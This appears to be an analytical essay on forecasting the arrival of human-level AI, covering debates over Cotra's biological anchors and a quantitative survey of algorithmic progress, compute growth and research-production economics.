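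Extra power also reduces how much the builders need to know, because it makes a working design easier to find. With engines 100 times as powerful for their weight, they could have used a very crude design, such as a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip. But some designs would still fail. Kokotajlo adds that such an engine would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine work.

One example is weak evidence, as Kokotajlo himself says. Another important limitation is that we understand the requirements for flight better than those for a mind. A flying machine has to hold up its own weight, so an engineer could have explained before anyone flew why the power-to-weight ratio had to matter. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a mind needs.

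### Is the estimate an upper bound?

Cotra's calculation might still be informative even if researchers find a method that needs less compute. If someone could produce human-level AI by training a brain-sized network with an enormous amount of compute, the requirement can't be higher than that amount. The imaginary Open Philanthropy in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* asks whether the estimate is therefore at least a soft upper bound.

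Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows whether the compute-heavy route works. He suspected that a network of GPT-3's design, scaled up to Cotra's estimate of brain size, would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3. Later models provided a test of this prediction. Moravec had made the same kind of assumption as Cotra when he expected a fast enough computer to produce a mind.

His imaginary opponent then points out that this undermines his other complaint.

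- If the expensive route works, Cotra's date is a soft upper bound, and new discoveries will probably make it too late.
- If the expensive route doesn't work, the true requirement could be higher than Cotra's figure, and nobody can predict that her date is too late.

Yudkowsky had said both that the estimate was not a bound and that it was predictably too high. He concedes that "there's some justice" in the objection, and now holds that a biological estimate by itself is very little evidence about when AI will arrive. He thinks Cotra's dates are too late, but he bases this on his own understanding of AI. He declines to name a median year, though he admits that his behaviour suggests one well before 2050.

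The new position is consistent, but it concedes a lot, because someone could accept all his criticisms of biological anchors and still have no reason to expect AI any sooner. To expect it sooner, they would also have to share his view that the next paradigm will replace brute force with knowledge, and that it will come soon enough to matter. Alexander notes that the same criticism would have applied to every earlier forecaster, and that Moravec erred by expecting AI too soon. Deep learning might fail to produce human-level AI, and the right idea might take decades or centuries to find. Or the next paradigm might need even more compute, as the last one did.

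So far, Yudkowsky's separate judgement has done better than his argument. By 2026 Astral Codex Ten was calling Cotra's conclusion "twenty years too late".

Whether the forecasts run late or early depends mostly on how likely the compute-heavy route is to work. Cotra gave only a 10% chance that all her anchors were too low. Yudkowsky thought it "probably false" that the architecture she described could produce human-level intelligence at all, which implies a more than 50% chance that it couldn't. They may not have been judging quite the same thing, since Yudkowsky had GPT-3's exact design in mind. Karnofsky thought a fairly similar design, with decades of improvements in how people train it, would probably work.

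### Karnofsky's defence

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, an essay for sceptics, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard. Cotra's calculation "acts as if" somebody will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, and he thinks this almost certainly won't happen. He expects narrow systems to become profitable first, which will attract money and researchers and produce data for training broader ones. Eventually, he thinks, some combination of systems will be able to automate much of science without any single giant training run. He also accepts that compute is probably not the only obstacle, because an AI can't learn to do research by trial and error unless someone finds a way to give it a huge number of tries.

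Karnofsky values the calculation because it limits which dates are reasonable. On Cotra's figures, by 2060 developers will be able to afford about the biggest training runs anyone could imagine needing. They will also have had 40 years to solve the other problems, about the time between the Apple IIe and Karnofsky's essay. If they could afford to build human-level AI by brute force by then, he would be mildly surprised if they hadn't managed it some other way.

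| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Probabilities he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

When Karnofsky says he would be mildly surprised if something didn't happen, he usually means it has a 60% or 65% chance. He lowered this forecast to 50% because he thinks people who predict something so dramatic have a burden of proof. Cotra did something similar when she treated her date as a central estimate, although someone might find a method that needs less compute before then. Both therefore chose later dates than the bounding argument alone would suggest.

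Karnofsky successfully answers the charge that the forecast assumes AI will come from one particular method, but his answer concedes much of the critics' case. An upper bound is meant to be too high, so anyone who defends 2052 as an upper bound on the likely date should expect AI earlier, unless something other than compute delays it. The defence also requires the compute-heavy method, or something close to it, to work.

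Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon a new paradigm would arrive. Karnofsky saw no particular reason to expect one within 15 years. Neural networks had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and he thought the field had probably changed paradigms more often in the past because it was making less progress. Yudkowsky was certain that better paradigms exist but admitted that he knew far less about when people would find them.

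### Compute and research labour

In the top-voted comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman agrees that progress depends on compute, researchers and time. But over the history of AI, compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on AI by only a few. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. He concludes that compute should have "pride of place" in a forecast because it is the input that has changed the most.

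Shulman thinks this makes compute informative even if nobody knows the exact requirement. Suppose we spread our probability evenly over the 17 orders of magnitude between a human lifetime and all of evolution. A decade in which the compute for the largest training runs grows by five orders of magnitude covers 29% of that range. A later decade in which it grows by only one covers 6%. The chance of reaching human-level AI is therefore highest while spending is growing fast, and it falls if growth slows before we get there.

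Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that algorithms can improve even when the amount of research labour stays constant. A field that employs 1,000 people for 30 years has no growth in labour, yet by the end it has 30,000 person-years of research to draw on. She also asked whether anyone believed that a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program that answered with stock phrases, could compete with GPT-3 if it had enough compute.

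Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, replied that more compute improves each algorithm within a certain range, beyond which the returns fall off steeply. Within the old algorithm's range, a new algorithm is only somewhat better. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving at scales where the old one has stopped. Xu therefore credits most of the progress to compute, even though the algorithms "unlocked" it.

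Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old method stops improving at 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a new one gets the same results with a third of the compute and keeps improving up to 10²⁵. Someone with a small computer needs only a third as much compute as before, while someone with a large one can get results that the old method could not reach with any amount of compute. Xu would credit the extra seven orders of magnitude to hardware, but Kosoy could just as well credit them to the idea that made them useful. There is no correct way to divide the credit, because the further improvement requires both the hardware and the idea.

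A forecaster can ask whether the hardware or the algorithm will arrive later without deciding how much credit each deserves for progress. If researchers reliably find the right algorithm soon after computers can run it, hardware determines the date. Shulman's evidence for this is that new algorithms often work badly on old hardware, so people had little chance of discovering them sooner. The Netflix Prize is evidence that the algorithm can arrive later, if Yudkowsky is right that the contestants were held back more by not knowing how to train deep networks than by a lack of computers.

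Kosoy also noticed that Xu's account poses a problem for Cotra's model. If every algorithm eventually stops benefiting from more compute, the neural networks of 2020 may stop benefiting before they reach human level, and their successors may need a completely different amount of compute. That would remove the basis for the three neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the model's weight.

### Which premises survive

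Nobody in this dispute denies that the date of human-level AI depends on hardware, knowledge, and the hardware needed at each level of knowledge. Cotra's model has much the same structure. Yudkowsky exaggerates when he says that forecasters can graph only the hardware, because OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* had already graphed the falling compute needed to match AlexNet. But his objection is correct for human-level AI, because nobody can make such a graph for it until it has been built.

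The claim that biology is useless is also too strong. Kokotajlo's engine example shows that a biological comparison can work when it uses the right quantity. The total computation evolution used also gives a loose upper bound on the compute requirement if, as Karnofsky thinks, people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. Neither point supports a central estimate like 2052.

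The premise that the compute requirement falls holds almost by definition, since discovering a method doesn't increase the compute that older ones need. The remaining premise, that much of the fall will come from methods nobody can name yet, is more persuasive the further ahead one looks. Somebody making a ten-year forecast in 2020 could reasonably rely on deep learning, but that is much harder to justify over 32 years. Moravec's forecast in *Mind Children*, published 32 years before Cotra's report, did not include a training run.

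## How much algorithms have improved, and why

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress only on things AI already does. They choose a level of performance and compare how much compute an earlier and a later system used to reach it. The ratio is the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which compute would have to rise to match the better algorithm's benefit. If an old method takes 3×10²⁰ FLOP and a new one takes 10²⁰, the gain is 3.

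If the critics are right about insight, the gains from better algorithms should be large and come mostly from a few new ideas. Both seem true of language models, but the largest gains appeared only because training budgets grew.

### Image recognition

The 44-fold reduction in training computation that Cotra relied on comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained network designs published since 2012 from scratch and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet. The best design of 2019 needed 22 times fewer passes over the training pictures and half as much arithmetic per pass. They credit several general ideas, such as leaving out most connections between neurons and adding shortcuts that let signals skip layers.

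The figure depends on arbitrary choices. AlexNet's original training ran for 90 passes but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The level of performance chosen matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed to classify 60% of pictures correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every three weeks.

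This method also leaves out the first breakthrough, the ideas behind AlexNet, because no earlier system could match AlexNet and so the measurement starts with it. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown suspected that 44 was far too low.

### Language models

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the losses of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted them to a formula of this form:

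loss = *A* / (effective parameters)^α + *B* / (effective data)^β

One estimate assumes that better algorithms make each parameter and each word of training text more effective by a constant percentage each year. Its best fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Extrapolating this kind of estimate over 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, which later papers often quote for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues themselves call the extrapolation naive, and their data contain no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same nine years, so it still contributed more orders of magnitude than algorithms.

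They also estimated the gain from the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models have used since 2017. Their median estimate was a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. The median is about a fifth of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the formula leaves out differences in algorithm quality between developers in the same year. If better algorithms let developers use less data, models trained on a lot of data will tend to have worse algorithms, which makes extra data look less useful than it is. Too much of the improvement is then attributed to the passing years, so the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. If the best developers also use the most data, the estimate is too low. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year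 could be estimated as 93% or 16.5%.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress seems too high. Their fit gives an exponent for data of about 0.04, while controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by that exponent, so Whitfill's first-pass correction makes progress nine times slower. Because growth compounds, a 22,000-fold gain over nine years would shrink to a threefold one. Later experiments have found considerably larger gains than that even in small models, so the full correction is probably too big.

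### Newer estimates

Estimates published since 2025 are generally higher but no more precise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists several, with error bars that run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. One comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into a single scale of capability. Its main method gives a sixfold improvement a year. A simpler method, based on finding new models that match older ones with less compute, gives a central estimate of tenfold a year and a range from 2 to 400.

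With so few models to compare, a single pair can give an absurd estimate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of about 240-million-fold in a year. Estimates are also less reliable because companies rarely publish their training compute and some tune their models to the tests.

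The published estimates mostly leave out post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI cites 5- to 30-fold gains from individual post-training techniques. It estimates a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article and led the 2024 study, guesses that the total improvement is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. But Ho also finds the tenfold rate hard to believe, because it implies a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which have fairly similar designs.

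### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older or simpler version (an ablation), and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

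| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A better procedure for adjusting parameters (AdamW) | 1.67 |
| A better way to encode the order of words | 1.44 |
| A better formula for how artificial neurons respond | 1.17 |
| A better schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

The team built a "retro" Transformer that undid four of the changes made since 2017. If the separate gains from those changes had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

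Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer can look directly at all the earlier words. Multiplying the separate gains together gave 21.7, but the measured overall gain was 7.9. They suggest that parts designed to work together work less well when one of them is changed. A modern car with a Model T engine might drive worse than a Model T did, so someone who tested only the engine would exaggerate its importance.

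They then added rough figures from other studies for three improvements they could not easily test: better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of a network for each token. This brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Why a gain can depend on scale

Most of the missing factor may come from the difference in scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. The trick of summing numbers in pairs likewise saves more effort when there are more numbers.

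The size of the effect follows from the two loss curves. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, so we leave that part out. Suppose that with compute *C* the old method has a remaining loss of *aC*^(−α) and the new one has *bC*^(−β). If the old method uses *C* and the new one needs *C′* to match it, then

*b* × *C′*^(−β) = *a* × *C*^(−α)

Solving for the new method's compute gives

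*C′* = (*b*/*a*)^(1/β) × *C*^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain is *C* divided by *C′*:

gain = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the exponent of *C* is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain grows with scale for as long as the two curves hold.

Gundlach and colleagues found *a* = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and *b* = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the modern Transformer. With these values, the formula becomes approximately 0.00024 × *C*^0.28.

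| Compute used by the LSTM | Compute a Transformer needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.4×10¹⁵ FLOP | 7 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2×10¹⁷ FLOP | 49 |
| 10²² FLOP | 3×10¹⁹ FLOP | 340 |

The Transformer is the same in every row. Its gain over LSTMs rises almost fiftyfold as compute budgets grow from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP, without any new invention.

The estimated gain also depends on which model's compute budget we fix. If the Transformer gets 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need about 3×10²⁵ to match it, so the gain is roughly 3,200-fold instead of 340-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' totals for 2023 correspond to this way of counting, with an assumed budget of 1.3×10²² FLOP.

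| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The second change came from DeepMind's Chinchilla study. Under OpenAI's earlier advice, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of text should grow by about the same factor. The choice of rule makes little difference for small models, but following the wrong one wastes more compute at large scales.

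These two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain, measured in orders of magnitude. That gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues think better data, better tokens or many small improvements could explain the difference.

This result also makes any single annual rate of algorithmic progress misleading. If developers trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer on a larger budget each year, their algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. They wouldn't improve at all against ordinary Transformers, because in this analysis mixture-of-experts gives the same twofold gain over them at every scale.

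*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme version of this. In the usual model, capability equals algorithm quality multiplied by training compute. In the alternative, it equals compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller. With compute at 100 units, raising quality from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the developer buys more compute.

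### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest model in these scaling runs had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 is about 6,000 times bigger. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Extending the curves to 2023 compute budgets therefore requires extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude.

Small errors in the slopes change the estimate a lot over that distance. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be from 485 to about 36,000. The two large changes account for most of the gain across that range, but 88% is only a rough estimate of their share.

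The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. With better settings, the LSTM curve might be steeper. A weakness of the figure for dividing compute between model size and data is that it assumes developers followed OpenAI's advice before 2022.

Scale might matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 for a budget of 10²² FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 for 10²⁰ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 uses this technique, which Yudkowsky had doubted would prove useful.

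### Better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of it, though he thought new designs and training methods had begun to contribute more by then. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages. They now filter those pages heavily and add text that other models have written, and the biggest companies spend billions of dollars on data.

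Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They chose a public model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained a model for every combination of design and text, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of progress gave a gain of 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better designs.

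Those two figures multiply to 44, but the newest design trained on the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest design trained on the oldest data. Patel and Han call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, though, they overlap considerably, much like the improvements inside Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer.

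The experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the largest improvement. Patel and Han also think newer designs were valuable mainly because they let developers use much more compute without training breaking down, and an experiment on small models wouldn't show this. Better data may matter less at large scales, because a big model can learn from mediocre text. Forethought cites one study in which filtering the data helped small training runs but became harmful with enough compute.

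Training a small model to copy a larger one can look like an even bigger gain. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the original. Copying reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it can't explain how the first model acquired them.

| Estimate | What it covers | Compute saving per year |
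|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | about 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text, at the growing budgets of 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Easy tests at a fixed small budget, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many tests combined | 6× |
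| Epoch AI | Ho's overall guess, including post-training | 10× |

The two lowest figures for language models come from the two studies that ran controlled experiments. Those experiments used small models and left out post-training, so they don't rule out the higher figures.

### Yudkowsky's two tests

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky applied Cotra's assumption that the compute requirement halves every two to three years to the past. If the assumption were right, methods from before the Transformer should have been able to match GPT-2, released in 2019, with about twice the compute. Over a decade the requirement would halve three or four times, so the techniques of 2006 should have been able to produce professional-level Go play with 8 to 16 times the compute used by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky found both conclusions absurd. His imaginary opponents insist that their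 model fits the past very well, but he left their explanation blank because he couldn't guess what it would be.

Nobody seems to have run either test in full, but the evidence on GPT-2 is strong. Hernandez and Brown found that the Transformer needed a ninth of the compute to match a translation system from only a year earlier. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's gain over LSTMs was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets.

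GPT-2 was larger still, with 1.5 billion parameters. It trained mostly on about 9 billion tokens, so a single pass over its text took about 8×10¹⁹ FLOP. At that budget, Gundlach and colleagues' curves for LSTMs and early Transformers imply a gain of about 260-fold. This estimate extrapolates the curves a long way, and a well-tuned LSTM might do better. But even the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range for the Transformer, 3.3-fold, is more than the twofold gain Yudkowsky derived from Cotra's assumption.

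Cotra could fairly object that her rate was an average over decades and that Yudkowsky chose to test it on the two years around the biggest jump. But the longer record doesn't support her rate either. A 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 means that the compute required halved about every 11 months.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain over the same period was only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which means the compute needed halved every two and a half years. Cotra's rate is therefore close to the rate of algorithmic progress for someone using a small, fixed amount of compute, but far too slow for developers whose compute was growing.

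The AlphaGo test is harder to judge because the evidence is a guess about a system that nobody built. Hernandez and Brown imagined scaling up DQN, a 2013 DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games, until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo. They thought this "could easily have needed 1000x or more" compute. DQN is seven years newer than Yudkowsky's test allows, so the techniques of 2006 might have needed even more.

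If a method stops improving before it reaches the required level, no amount of compute is enough and the gain from a better one is infinite. The neural networks of 2006 may have been in that position, since researchers couldn't yet train deep ones. But other Go programs relied on search and could use extra compute. A 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which Hernandez and Brown cite, found that algorithms in several fields, including chess and Go, had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware, and that progress was fairly smooth. Yudkowsky is probably right about AlphaGo too, but the evidence is much weaker than for GPT-2.

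### New programs on old machines

Chess lets us separate ideas from hardware more directly, because modern programs still run on very old computers. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Michael Hippke reported in *Measuring hardware overhang* that the modern program Stockfish could play at the same level on a 100-megahertz 486, a home computer chip available in 1994. By this measure, the improvement in software was worth about a hundredfold increase in compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

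In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke put Stockfish's rating at about 3,400 on a modern machine and 3,000 on a 1997 home computer. He now estimated the gain from better algorithms at two to three orders of magnitude. Over roughly two decades, that means the compute needed for a given level of play halved every two to three years, the same rate Cotra assumed for AI. However, Hippke's original experiment gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which a 486 could have used but almost none had.

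For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, he tried the reverse, running an old program, Rebel 6, on a modern computer against Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so fast hardware did not make up for old algorithms. But because Rebel never won or drew, the results can't be used to measure how far behind it was.

Other fields have similar results. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Better algorithms had therefore helped about as much as better hardware over those two decades.

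In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits. Modern training techniques cut its error rate by 60% without making the network bigger.

### Large ideas and large computers

The chess results are good evidence for what McCarthy told Moravec in the 1970s. For at least one task that people once considered a test of intelligence, an ordinary computer from 1994 was fast enough to match the world champion, and only the program was missing. The results also show that improvement doesn't require a large budget.

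The value of the Transformer, the biggest idea in language modelling, apparently depended on how much compute was available. At 2023 budgets it easily meets the definition of an insight, because it cut the compute requirement by a factor in the hundreds. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the factor was about 7. If we extend the curves for the Transformer and the LSTM downwards, they cross near 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would have been the better choice. That is another risky extrapolation, but Ho and colleagues also note that older designs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scales. Somebody who thought of the Transformer decades earlier might have tested it on the computers of the time and dropped it.

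This fits Mark Xu's view that new algorithms matter most at large scales. Forethought calculates, from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the compute budgets developers actually had. If budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, almost all of it from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

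Forecasters who extrapolate the measured rate of algorithmic progress are therefore also assuming that budgets will keep growing as they have, by about fourfold a year for notable models. If budgets stop growing, the measured rate will probably overstate future progress. Forethought adds that it could also understate it, since the ideas that work at future scales may be better than those that worked at past ones.

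The other difficulty for forecasters is that there were only two large changes. One corrected earlier advice about how to divide a compute budget. The other was a new design, which accounts for 72% of the measured progress, and one example isn't enough to estimate how often such designs appear.

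## Whether insight can outpace compute over several decades

Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply to give effective compute, so we can compare their contributions by counting orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range from four to six. Fivefold growth is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, they add another 0.48, or 41% of the total growth in effective compute. Their share is 32% at the 2.1-fold rate from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments and 59% at Ho's later guess of tenfold.

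Other published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a two- to sixfold improvement a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Nobody can say with confidence whether hardware or algorithms contribute more today, but over several decades it matters more which slows down first.

### How long physical growth can last

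Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year for decades, because most of that growth comes from bigger budgets. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows only about 1.3-fold a year. To sustain fivefold growth, spending on the largest training runs has to grow about 3.8-fold a year. At the price and full speed of an RTX 4090, the compute for Grok 4 would cost about $100 million. After ten years of 3.8-fold annual growth, a single run would cost about $70 trillion, more than half of what the world economy produces in a year.

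Some of the growth in training compute has come from training for longer. Epoch AI finds that leading training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit that developers should reach around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth a year becomes about 3.6-fold. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, gets nearly the same figure, 3.55-fold a year, by comparing the chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with those planned for a data centre in Texas in 2026.

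The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year. In May 2026 Epoch AI still expected the top companies' capacity to grow about fourfold over the following year, but they can outgrow the industry only until they own most of its chips.

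Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends could feasibly continue until 2030. According to the report, the most likely causes of an earlier slowdown are a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the power available to a network of American data centres by 2030 would support a training run of 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ FLOP, or 40 to 4,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Very large data centres also take longer to build. Epoch AI puts the lead time for Meta's Hyperion data centre at four to five years.

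Funding may run short before electricity does. In November 2026 the chip analysts SemiAnalysis cut their forecast of 2030 spending on AI chips to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at AI companies, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2030. After that, budgets grow with the economy at 3% a year and compute per dollar keeps growing 1.3-fold a year, so training compute grows 1.34-fold a year. The table gives gains from the end of 2026 in orders of magnitude, starting from threefold annual progress in algorithms.

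| | Physical, 10 years | Algorithms, 10 years | Algorithms' share | Physical, 30 years | Algorithms, 30 years | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows | 7.0 | 4.8 | 41% | 21.0 | 14.3 | 41% |
| Only compute slows | 3.6 | 4.8 | 57% | 6.1 | 14.3 | 70% |
| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 3.6 | 2.4 | 41% | 6.1 | 4.2 | 41% |

If algorithms keep improving at the old rate after compute slows, insight becomes the main source of progress within a decade and accounts for most of the total over 30 years. If algorithms slow down along with compute, their share of progress never rises, and total progress over 30 years is ten orders of magnitude smaller. So the claim that ideas matter more than hardware in the long run depends on whether researchers can keep finding good ideas without ever more compute. Much of the measured progress appeared only because budgets grew,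 which is one reason to doubt that they can.

### A formula for research

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI:

improvement per year = θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

*A* is the quality of current algorithms, *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour and θ is a constant. *F* combines compute and labour into a single quantity of research effort. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last, which is usually described as ideas getting harder to find.

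We can use the formula to estimate how fast algorithms would improve if research effort stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. The simplest version of the formula that fits this has φ = 0 and λ = 1, so a fixed effort adds the same amount of efficiency each year. Algorithms would then become about 12 times as efficient in ten years and 34 times in 30, whereas tripling every year would make them about 59,000 times as efficient in ten. Kosoy was right that a constant number of researchers would keep accumulating knowledge, but on these assumptions their progress would fall far behind the recent trend.

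Since compute growth seems likely to slow first, we need to know whether labour can make up for the slowdown. The *elasticity of substitution* (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. For a taxi firm's cars and drivers, σ is near zero, because each car needs one driver however much drivers cost.

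The next table shows what this means for a laboratory whose compute is fixed. It assumes that compute and labour start out equally important.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and extra labour cannot raise research effort past a ceiling. In the 0.5 row, the ceiling is double the original effort. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute.

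### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and the companies used far more compute per employee. This gave σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Their other version of the model measures *K* as the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. Each FLOP got cheaper, but models grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than salaries. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if they needed them. This version gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would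 mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

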